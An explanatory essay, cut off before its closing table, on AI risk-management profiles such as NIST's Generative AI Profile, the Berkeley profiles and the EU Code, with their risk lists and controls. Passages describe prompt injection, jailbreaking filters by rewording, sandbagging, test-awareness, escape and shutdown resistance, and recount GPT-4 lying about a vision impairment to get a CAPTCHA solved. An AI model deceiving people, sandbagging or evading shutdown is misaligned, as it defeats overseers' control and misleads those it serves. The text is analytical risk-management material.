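# AI risk profiles and risk-management templates for large language models: what they contain and how they are used

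## What a risk profile is and where it came from

A risk profile for large language models is a published document that lists the risks these models pose and recommends practices for dealing with them. The best-known example is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it as a companion to the more general *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or AI RMF for short. Both are voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that follow them. A company can adopt every recommendation on paper without making its chatbot any safer, so it is harder to determine whether the practices reduce harm than to describe what they contain.

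### The model, the system and the use

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It produces text by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for the harm these models cause, distinguishes them by their scale, meaning their billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training on large and varied collections of text.

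Users almost always interact with a system that combines the model with other software, such as a search tool, a store of company documents or a filter on the answers. An agent is a system that can take actions towards a goal. According to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

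Risk also depends on how a system is used. The same system might summarise patient records in a hospital and draft advertisements for a shoe shop. It may state falsehoods with equal confidence in both places, which NIST calls confabulation, but only the errors in the hospital can lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

A developer is the organisation that builds a model, and a deployer is one that uses it in a product or process. Chaturvedi and colleagues also distinguish "integrators", who connect the model to data and tools, and "overseers". Knowledge about risk is scattered among these parties. NIST notes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. A developer may also not disclose how it measures risk.

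The system also keeps changing. Developers revise the model, its safety layers and its standing instructions after release, while deployers alter the documents it searches. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a regulator may so inspect one system and find a different one running the following week. This makes an assessment with no version or date hard to rely on.

### Risk, and what remains of it

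NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. As a formula:

R = f(p, m)

where p is the probability and m the magnitude. NIST does not fix f. The simplest choice is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital's system writes 10,000 summaries a month, that one in 1,000 contains a serious falsehood, and that one in 20 of those falsehoods leads to a wrong treatment. The hospital should then expect half a wrong treatment a month, or six a year.

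A control is any policy, procedure or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. The hospital might have a nurse check each summary against the record. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, how it behaves or how well a safeguard works. One evaluation would supply the figure of one in 1,000, and another would measure how many of the false summaries the nurses catch. If they catch eight in ten, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the control, is about 1.2 wrong treatments a year. Without the second evaluation, the hospital would not know its residual risk.

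NIST defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, a definition it takes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Treatment here means mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. The AI RMF is not quite consistent, because its list of recommended outcomes, which also appears online as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, that would leave out the 1.2 wrong treatments a year, since the hospital did mitigate the risk that causes them. The ISO definition includes them, so it better describes the risk a patient faces.

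Whether 1.2 a year is acceptable depends on the hospital's risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST lets organisations set their own tolerance within legal and sector limits. However, it says that if severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

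Multiplying likelihood by severity can give a tiny chance of disaster the same score as a daily nuisance, though few people would want to treat them alike. Often there are no figures to multiply. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that the field had no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and cautioned that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

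The AI RMF sorts the work of managing risk into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture. Map establishes the context of a system and what could go wrong in it. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the decisions that follow, including the response when something fails. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. Here is one subcategory from each function, with what it could mean for the hospital:

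| Function | Example subcategory | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 1.6: the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems | The summariser appears on a central list |
| Map | 5.1: the organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Staff estimate how often a false summary reaches a doctor, and what happens then |
| Measure | 2.6: the organisation regularly evaluates safety and shows that residual risk is within its tolerance | Testers compare samples of summaries with the records, before launch and after |
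| Manage | 2.4: the organisation has the means, and has assigned the responsibility, to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | A particular person can switch the summariser off |

Govern applies throughout the other three functions. Once it is in place, NIST expects most organisations to start with Map, which should tell them enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. Otherwise, they can carry out the functions in any order. NIST adds that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may choose among the subcategories according to its resources.

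This flexibility lets both a small charity and a large bank use the framework, but it leaves out detail. Govern 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" but doesn't specify what the inventory must record or how often it must be updated. A hospital could claim to meet it with either a two-year-old spreadsheet or a live register. NIST uses profiles to supply the missing detail for specific technologies and industries.

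### Profiles and the documents people confuse with them

NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples of settings that could each have one. A cross-sectoral profile, such as the Generative AI Profile, covers models or activities that many industries share. NIST's examples of these activities include the use of large language models.

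NIST also uses "profile" for a description that an organisation writes of itself. A "current profile" describes how the organisation manages AI today, and a "target profile" describes the outcomes it wants. Comparing the two shows the gaps. A company that says it "has a NIST profile" could therefore mean either that it has adopted NIST's published advice or that it has described its own practices.

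Risk profiles are older than NIST's AI framework. Pascoe (2022), who led NIST's Cybersecurity Framework programme, presented the planned AI profiles at a workshop in October 2022 alongside existing cybersecurity profiles, including one for positioning, navigation and timing services. NIST invited outsiders to contribute, and the US State Department later wrote a profile on AI and human rights. NIST prescribes no layout, which is one reason profiles by different authors can look very different. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University offers a blank form, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*.

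That form is a template for writing a profile. It is easily confused with a template that a developer fills in to describe one model's risks, test results and safeguards, such as the Safety and Security Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. NIST's Generative AI Profile is not about any particular model, so it cannot be used as evidence that a given model is safe, whereas a completed model report at least contains claims that an outsider could check.

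Other guides are written for examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued one on 4 November 2026 through the bulletin OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The guide itself, OCC (2026), describes sixteen areas, from the permitted use of a system to internal audit, that examiners may consider when they look at a bank's use of AI. It creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm's client note Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the guide, because its examiners may use it.

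### From the framework to the Generative AI Profile

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, drafts in March and August 2022, and the finished framework on 26 January 2023. Most of this work came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The framework applies to AI in general and has no separate section on systems that generate text or images.

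President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic text, images, video or audio. The profile therefore covers more than language models.

NIST drew on a public working group, which met in an online workspace and limited itself to four considerations: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. The profile's suggested actions mainly address these four, so thin treatment of another subject may reflect the group's limited scope more than a judgement that the subject is unimportant. NIST announced that future revisions would add further subcategories, risks and actions.

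NIST (2024) published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and replaced it with the final version on 26 July. The profile defines twelve risks and suggests more than two hundred actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the AI RMF with the EU's AI Act and an international management standard.

### After the executive order

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The order had prompted the profile, which still cites it on its first page, but the rescission did not withdraw the profile or the AI RMF. Dhiman notes that the AI RMF stayed in force as voluntary guidance and that organisations continued to use it widely. Legislation can also give a voluntary framework legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, in which a company answers a claim by showing that it followed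 the framework. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The White House intervened more directly on 23 July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan. The plan instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF, according to a notice now attached to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), an online extract from the framework. This plainly covers parts of the existing text, such as the one of the six Govern categories that concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is less certain whether it covers the subcategory on the environmental impact of training models, since environmental impact is broader than climate change.

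According to NIST, the instruction mentions the AI RMF but not the Generative AI Profile. But the profile's twelve risks include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which includes large-scale disinformation, so the profile would not fit well with a framework revised this way.

In September 2026, Executive Order 14434 made "super intelligence" (SI) the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence. OCC explains that the new term refers to the technologies already covered by the statutory definition of AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An "SI system" in US government documents from the autumn of 2026 may therefore be an ordinary customer-service chatbot, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

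### Has NIST revised either document?

Secondary accounts conflict on this, and NIST's own pages are the better guide. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still stated that version 1.0 "is being revised", offered that version for download, and dated the Generative AI Profile's release to July 2024. In August, the notice on the NIST extract described a revised version as "in progress". NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page put online in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026, has the new term in its title but lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

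These pages contain no announcement of a new edition of either document, so the current texts in December 2026 still appear to be AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023) and the Generative AI Profile (July 2024), with a revision of the AI RMF under way.

Some of the confusion probably comes from related documents. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which doesn't change the two existing texts. The withdrawn draft of April 2024 also remains online under the same number as the final profile, NIST AI 600-1. Readers can check whether the AI RMF has been revised by looking at its version number, because NIST committed to changing 1.0 to 1.1 for a minor revision and changing the first digit only for a major one. NIST also expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

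## How profiles choose and define the risks

The Generative AI Profile covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST names twelve and tags its suggested actions with the risks they address, so a company that starts from the profile will mostly look for these twelve. Some of the examples below come from NIST, and the rest illustrate its definitions.

### The twelve risks

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
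| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A chatbot pulls together scattered public facts about a pathogen for someone with no scientific training |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement and hate, and advice on self-harm or crime | A chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm |
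| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | A model reproduces someone's phone number from its training text |
| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the computing that models need | Summarising a text takes more energy than sorting it into a category |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, unequal performance, and outputs that are too alike | An image generator, asked for pictures of judges, produces few women |
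| Human-AI configuration | People trust a system too much or too little, treat it as human or become emotionally entangled with it | A nurse stops checking summaries because they are usually right |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misleading content, by accident or on purpose | A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spreads online and stocks briefly fall |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI system itself | Hidden text in a web page makes an assistant send out private files |
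| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets | A model reproduces pages of a copyrighted novel |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Easier production of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of adults without their consent | An app makes a fake intimate picture of a real person |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody has vetted or can trace | A supplier builds on a model whose training data it cannot inspect |

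Some of these definitions are broader than their names suggest. Confabulation, for instance, includes plausible reasoning attached to a wrong conclusion and answers that contradict the user's own document. It happens because next-word prediction follows statistical patterns in the training text, which often produces true sentences but sometimes produces false ones.

Models can harm privacy by revealing memorised personal details under attack, or by combining information from different places to infer details that nobody disclosed. NIST also counts wrong inferences as privacy harms. For example, a lender that believes a model's false guess about an applicant's health may refuse the loan.

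Information security covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads. The attacker can enter them through the chat window (direct injection) or place them in a web page or email that the system later retrieves (indirect injection), which doesn't require access to the system. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data.

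Homogenisation, probably the least familiar risk on the list, occurs when many products use one underlying model. They all inherit its faults, and the model becomes a single point of failure. Developers can make this worse by relying too heavily on AI-generated text for training, which may cause "model collapse", in which some kinds of data disappear from the new model's output.

Bias raises the different problem of what to compare the system with. Suppose a transcription tool gets 98% of words right in one dialect and 90% in another. Speakers of the second dialect get worse service than speakers of the first, but perhaps better service than they had before. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about when such a gap is a harm, and highlights cases where someone ends up worse off than they would be without AI.

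### Overlaps, dimensions and groups

NIST labels some risks by their outcome and others by their source or by the thing at risk, so one event can fall under several headings. In the previous section's hospital example, a false summary leads to a wrong treatment. The falsehood is a confabulation. If the nurse approved the summary out of habit, the event is also a human-AI configuration problem, and if nobody can tell whether the model or a supplier's search tool caused the error, it also belongs under value chain. A hospital that counts incidents by category needs to decide whether to count this event once or three times.

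The profile also describes four dimensions along which risks vary:

- **Lifecycle stage** is when the risk arises, from design to decommissioning.
- **Scope** ranges from a single model or system, through a particular use, to the "ecosystem" beyond any one organisation, such as the labour market.
- **Source** is what gives rise to the risk: the model's design, training or operation, its inputs or outputs, or human behaviour.
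- **Time scale** is how quickly the harm appears.

The false summary arises in operation, within one use, from both the model and the nurse's habits, and it can do harm the same day. A loss of public trust caused by disinformation is an ecosystem risk that may take years to develop. Scope probably matters most in practice, because it affects who can act. The hospital can check its own summaries, but it can't stop a whole industry from depending on one model.

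In a footnote, NIST suggests a simpler grouping, which it derived partly from the UK's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI:

- **Malfunction:** confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, harmful bias and homogenisation, value chain, and data privacy.
- **Misuse:** CBRN, information integrity, information security, abusive content, human-AI configuration, and data privacy.
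- **Societal risks:** environmental impacts, intellectual property, and data privacy.

The footnote's grouping is only a rough aid. Data privacy appears in every group, and human-AI configuration appears under misuse even though it includes unintentional mistakes, such as a nurse trusting a summary too much. The footnote also uses a name from NIST's withdrawn April draft, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", although the final version of that risk also covers hateful content.

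*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several published taxonomies that divide AI risks differently. One sorts risks into seven domains and also by cause, meaning whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the act was intentional and when it happened. Another has thirteen categories of systemic risk, including warfare, irreversible change and harm to non-humans. There is no correct number of AI risks, so it is more useful to consider each list's purpose.

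### Lists that start from severe harm

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (the Berkeley profile) mainly for developers of the largest models. The profile, from the University of California's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, lists factors that could make a model's effects "significant, severe, or catastrophic". The more factors are present, the greater the likely impact, particularly if they interact in unpredictable ways.

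Two of the factors concern correlation: bias that affects large numbers of people in the same way, and failures that hit several critical services together. If ten hospitals have independent systems that each fail on one day in a hundred, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/100)^10, which is practically zero. If all ten run on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is one in a hundred. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, an average of one hospital every ten days. But when all ten fail together, patients can't go to another of the hospitals, and assessing each hospital separately will miss this.

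Other factors include misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, damage to democratic processes, direct physical harm through robots, and disruption of the labour market. Another group concerns the model's own behaviour. A developer may give it a badly chosen objective, as when a recommendation algorithm that maximises engagement learns to promote extremist content. A model may also manipulate or deceive people, recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging). The most serious risk listed is that people can no longer understand and control a system, for example because it escapes its test environment and copies itself to another computer.

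The Berkeley centre added a profile for AI agents in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes it as a 67-page document with seven categories of risk. Much of it concerns familiar risks that change when a system can act. If one agent confabulates, other agents can reuse the falsehood before any person reads it. A malicious prompt can spread between agents like a computer worm. An agent's memory makes leaks of personal data more likely, and the detailed logs that supervisors need can become a form of surveillance.

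The agentic profile treats loss of control as the most severe category of risk. This category includes agents that act faster than people can monitor them, undermine attempts to shut them down, or acquire resources and spread. The profile also warns that an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others. A company therefore cannot assess a team of agents just by combining separate assessments of each one.

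The European list is the shortest. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can sign this voluntary code as a way of meeting their obligations under the AI Act. The chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
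- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must consider all four and also look for others, drawing on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, which excludes many everyday harms. A separate catalogue of *sources* of systemic risk lists fourteen capabilities, ten tendencies and thirteen further conditions. It includes "hallucination" and discriminatory bias, so something NIST calls a risk may count only as a source of risk in the European code.

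The table compares the four lists. "Elsewhere" means that the Berkeley profile covers the subject outside its list of severe-harm factors. "Source" means that the subject appears in the European catalogue of causes, and "example" means that it appears among the illustrations of the five broad types of risk.

| Subject | Generative AI Profile (2024) | Berkeley profile (2025) | Agentic profile (2026), in PPC Land's summary | EU Code (2025) |
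| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Manipulation | Partly, as disinformation | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Omitted | Included | Included | Included |
| Interaction between agents | Omitted | Partly, as a feature of agentic systems | Included | Source |
| False statements | Included | Elsewhere | Included | Source |
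| Bias | Included | Included if correlated | Included | Source and example |
| Privacy | Included | Elsewhere | Included | Example |
| Jobs and the economy | Mentioned, but not one of the twelve | Included | Partly, as unequal access to agents | Example: economic security |
| Environment | Included | Elsewhere | Not mentioned | Example |
| Intellectual property | Included | Elsewhere | Not mentioned | Omitted |

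All four lists include weapons and cyberattacks. They differ most clearly on loss of control. Only NIST leaves it out, because of a rule about evidence.

### The rule on evidence

NIST's profile "focuses on risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base" and does not consider speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems.

There are good reasons for this rule. Most organisations have few people to spare for AI risk, and a hospital can check a sample of its AI-generated summaries for errors far more easily than it can test whether a future system would resist being switched off. The rule also requires anyone who wants to add a risk to show some evidence for it. Otherwise, a list could grow with every plausible story about what AI might do.

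The main objection is that there may be no evidence of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. A risk can be serious because its consequences would be enormous, even if nobody can estimate its probability. Evidence may also be missing because nobody has looked for it. NIST warns in its framework against treating an unmeasured risk as a low one.

It is also unclear what counts as evidence. Barrett and colleagues describe a test, reported by OpenAI in 2023, in which an early version of GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not specifically told it to lie. This is evidence that a model can deceive someone in pursuit of a goal, but much weaker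 evidence that it would do so without such prompting. Nobody was seriously harmed, so whether deception passes NIST's test depends on whether a laboratory demonstration is enough.

NIST did not apply the rule very strictly either. Its entry on CBRN weapons begins with what generative AI may do "in the future", then cites research that found little effect. By the same standard, NIST could have included loss of control with a note that the evidence was limited.

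Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even if they cannot yet measure them. This advice fits Measure 3.2, a subcategory of NIST's framework for risks that are difficult to assess. The European Commission invokes the precautionary principle in its chapter and asks signatories to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. However, people can disagree widely about where a trend leads.

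On balance, the evidence rule suits deployers better than leading developers. A deployer such as a hospital buys systems that already exist, but a developer may be training the "more advanced" system now and needs to consider its risks before there is evidence of them.

### How the biology entry aged

The profile's statement on biological weapons relies on evidence that may become outdated as models change. In July 2024, NIST reported that language models provided "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack, linking to studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. NIST limited this conclusion to the models of that time. It added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment, so the effect of AI would depend on whether information was the main obstacle.

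Within a year, leading developers had stopped relying on that conclusion for their newest models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with access to a model were much more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet.

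This evidence does not prove that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon. A good protocol does not guarantee success in a laboratory, and both companies acted because they were uncertain. But if a company had copied NIST's 2024 assessment into its risk register and rated the risk low on that basis, the rating would have been out of date by mid-2025.

The profile's heading on biological weapons stayed relevant longer than the evidence under it. Because NIST had included these weapons despite reassuring studies, companies that used the profile had a reason to revisit them, but they had no similar prompt for loss of control.

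The list is also out of date because its twelve risks do not include agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, has a category for them, and all the frameworks it links to that category date from 2025 and 2026. One of its examples is an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies managing agent risks as a key research direction and lists multi-agent systems among the less settled areas. The US government has begun a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative, and Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* recommends that companies take it into account.

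Regular revision would fix much of this, but NIST has not revised its 2024 list. Barrett and colleagues suggested annual updates to their own profile, and their January 2025 version expanded its treatment of deception and sandbagging. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

### Political choices

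Evidence does not settle which harms a government should ask companies to manage. For example, the AI Action Plan recommends dropping misinformation, climate change and diversity from the AI RMF. Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership* lists this recommendation under the aim of ensuring that advanced AI "protects free speech". According to EDUCAUSE's *Trump AI Action Plan*, the White House also intended to stop federal agencies from contracting with AI providers whose systems try to account for these issues. That restriction could influence companies more than a change to the AI RMF, which is voluntary.

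The same instruction, if applied to the Generative AI Profile, might affect the entries on harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts. The effect on bias is less clear, because a system that performs badly in one dialect is unreliable regardless of one's view of diversity programmes. The evidence rule would not justify removing these risks, since the fake Pentagon image did spread and researchers have measured the energy that models use.

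The argument for removal is instead about the proper role of government. Someone might accept that AI spreads falsehoods and still worry that officials who define misinformation will press companies to suppress lawful opinions. They might also regard data-centre emissions as a matter for energy policy. Supporters of the entries can reply that a company cannot responsibly manage a harm that its risk list omits. Both arguments depend on values, as did the original decision to include the entries.

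The wording of a risk also affects what a profile covers. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* notes that the plan treats malicious deepfakes as a growing threat and warns about fabricated evidence in court. NIST discusses deepfakes under information integrity, together with misinformation. A revised list could keep fabricated evidence as a risk and remove misinformation, although the same image generator can produce both.

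The European list reflects political choices too. Its test for systemic risk refers to the EU market, and its five broad types of risk include risks to fundamental rights, because both the test and the types come from EU law. A developer that signs the code must consider risks to the environment, non-discrimination and democratic processes when it compiles its own list, even if NIST removes related subjects from the American framework.

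## The controls that profiles prescribe

NIST lists twelve risks, then gives more than thirty pages of tables suggesting actions organisations can take to address them. The tables follow the order of the AI RMF's subcategories, so the actions for any one risk are scattered across the whole document. A reader concerned about confabulation has to read all of it or rely on the tags.

### How to read an action table

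Each row is one suggested action, with an identifier and a list of the risks it addresses. Under each subcategory's rows, NIST lists "AI actor tasks", meaning the kinds of work for which the actions are relevant. Here is the full entry for one action, with NIST's wording paraphrased:

| Part of the entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | GV-1.3-002: the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs, given its risk tolerance |
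| Suggested action | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria, and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. The thresholds and the review should reflect measurements of the system's capabilities and risks |
| Risks | CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Actor tasks | Governance and oversight |

The letters MP, MS and MG mark actions under Map, Measure and Manage. For the hospital in the earlier examples, GV-1.3-002 could mean refusing to launch the summariser if more than one summary in 1,000 contains a serious falsehood. NIST doesn't supply the number or a method for choosing it. The actor tasks suggest that whoever oversees the hospital's use of AI should decide, but they are only a rough guide because NIST assigns them to a whole subcategory and warns that not every task fits every action.

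The risk tags are also imprecise. MP-2.3-003 recommends fact-checking what a system generates, and MP-2.3-001 recommends comparing its output with known facts. Both would help against confabulation, but NIST tags them only with information integrity. In its April 2024 draft, NIST said it planned to put the actions online so that organisations could search them by keyword and risk. A hospital that searched for "confabulation" would miss these two.

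### How many actions there are

The final profile has 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

The draft of NIST's generative AI profile had about twice as many suggested actions as the final version. *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the draft's total at more than 400, and NIST asked commenters whether it could combine or condense some of them. One action can include several tasks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that NIST halved its advice. GV-6.2-003, on incidents involving a supplier's system, has six tasks, including rehearsing the response plan and deciding who is in charge of it.

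The actions are also spread unevenly across the risks. About seventy are tagged for information integrity, which fits the working group's focus on content provenance, and four are tagged for environmental impacts. The number of actions for a risk is therefore a poor measure of how serious it is.

### Controls on the organisation and its suppliers

A policy can reduce risk only by changing what people do. NIST suggests, for example, an acceptable-use policy with criteria for which questions a system should refuse to answer (GV-3.2-003), and protection for employees who report serious dangers to public safety (GV-2.1-005). Assigning roles can also change behavior. If nobody in the hospital is responsible for false summaries, the records department and the IT department can each assume that the other is dealing with them.

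An inventory helps an organisation find the systems affected by a newly discovered fault. GV-1.6-003 partly fills the gap in Govern 1.6 by suggesting that organisations record the underlying model and its version, known problems, the origin of data and who oversees the system. If a developer announces a flaw in one version, the hospital can look up which of its tools use that version. NIST still does not say how often to update the inventory. GV-1.6-002 also lets organisations define exemptions for AI embedded in other software, so an assistant inside a word processor could be left out even if staff paste patient records into it.

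Seventeen of the 58 Govern actions concern supplier checks. The hospital cannot inspect how a developer trained its model, so it has to obtain information and commitments by contract. NIST suggests including clauses that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006), requesting notification of serious incidents (GV-6.2-007), and looking the supplier up in databases of past incidents and vulnerabilities (GV-6.1-009). I think this advice favours large buyers, because a national hospital chain may get such clauses, while a single clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms.

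### Controls on the model and what it produces

MG-3.1-004 recommends that developers take reasonable measures to look for weapons information and protected works in training data and, where appropriate, remove them. A model cannot memorise a document it never processed, but it may still work out the contents from other material. NIST notes that increasingly capable models can produce synthetic abusive images even after training on "clean" data. Removal therefore prevents copying better than it prevents a model from combining harmless facts in new ways.

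Developers can change a trained model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Deployers can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a set of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. In the hospital's case, the system would give the model the patient's actual record. MG-3.1-001 lists both methods among the controls for third-party models. Fine-tuning a model for a new task may weaken its earlier safety training, and under MS-2.7-008, organisations should verify that this has not happened.

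Filters work outside the model. An input filter blocks a dangerous request before the model receives it, and an output filter blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it. They can use fixed rules or a second model that flags problems (MG-3.2-005). However, users can "jailbreak" a system by rewording a request until it gets past the restrictions. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and someone tries 20 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

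1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

so a filter that stops 95% of requests would fail to stop this person about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent. One good filter rule might block all 20, or the attacker might learn something from each failure. But the calculation shows why a filter's success rate on single requests can give a misleading picture of how well it resists a persistent attacker.

Limits on access reduce the number of people who can misuse a model or suffer from its faults. In a staged release (MG-1.3-001), a developer might begin with a few hundred testers and widen access only if no serious problem appears. Staged release helps most when the developer can still withdraw the model.

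Human oversight means that a person reviews a model's output before it takes effect. NIST recommends human moderation in settings where models demonstrably perform poorly (MG-3.2-008), and suggests recording the cases in which operators override a system (MS-4.2-004). If a nurse never corrects a system's summaries, the system may be excellent or the nurse may have stopped checking, and the override rate alone can't distinguish the two. The hospital could test this by inserting a few summaries that it knows to be false.

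The profile covers content provenance at length. Its methods include watermarks (signals hidden in generated content), cryptographic signatures and metadata about where a file came from. These methods can help people recognise a fake image, but they don't stop anyone from making one. Adversaries can also easily remove watermarks, as PPC Land reports from the Berkeley agentic profile. Provenance methods are of little use against confabulation, because the hospital could correctly label every summary as AI-generated and still give a doctor false information.

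### Controls for when something goes wrong

Monitoring is meant to shorten the time between a failure and the response. NIST suggests a minimum set of details for an incident report, including the date, the system, a description and the people affected (GV-4.3-002). It also recommends recording near misses (MG-4.3-002), which are valuable because they are usually more common than injuries. In the hospital example, ten seriously false summaries a month lead on average to one wrong treatment every two months, so a sudden doubling would show up much sooner in the number of false summaries than in the number of wrong treatments.

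Shutting down a system limits the harm it can do after people have noticed a problem. NIST recommends setting criteria in advance for deactivating a system (MG-2.4-004), presumably so that organisations do not have to invent them during a crisis. Switching a system off is much easier when there is an alternative. A hospital, for example, will be slow to turn off a summariser if its doctors no longer have time to write summaries themselves. NIST therefore also recommends telling users about workarounds (MG-2.4-001) and testing fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand (GV-6.2-006).

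Decommissioning, the permanent retirement of a system, has its own risks. GV-1.7-002 lists data leaks after shutdown, other systems' dependence on the retired system, and users' emotional entanglement with it. Emotional entanglement would hardly matter for the summariser but could matter a great deal for a companion chatbot.

### Policies, technical measures and measured results

As a rough check on whether the NIST profile mainly asks for more documents, the table sorts a sample of its 212 actions by what each one's main instruction would produce. The sample is every fourth action in NIST's order, from GV-1.3-001 to MG-4.3-003, for a total of 53. An action to "establish policies" for testing counts as a document, and an action to carry out the test counts as a test.

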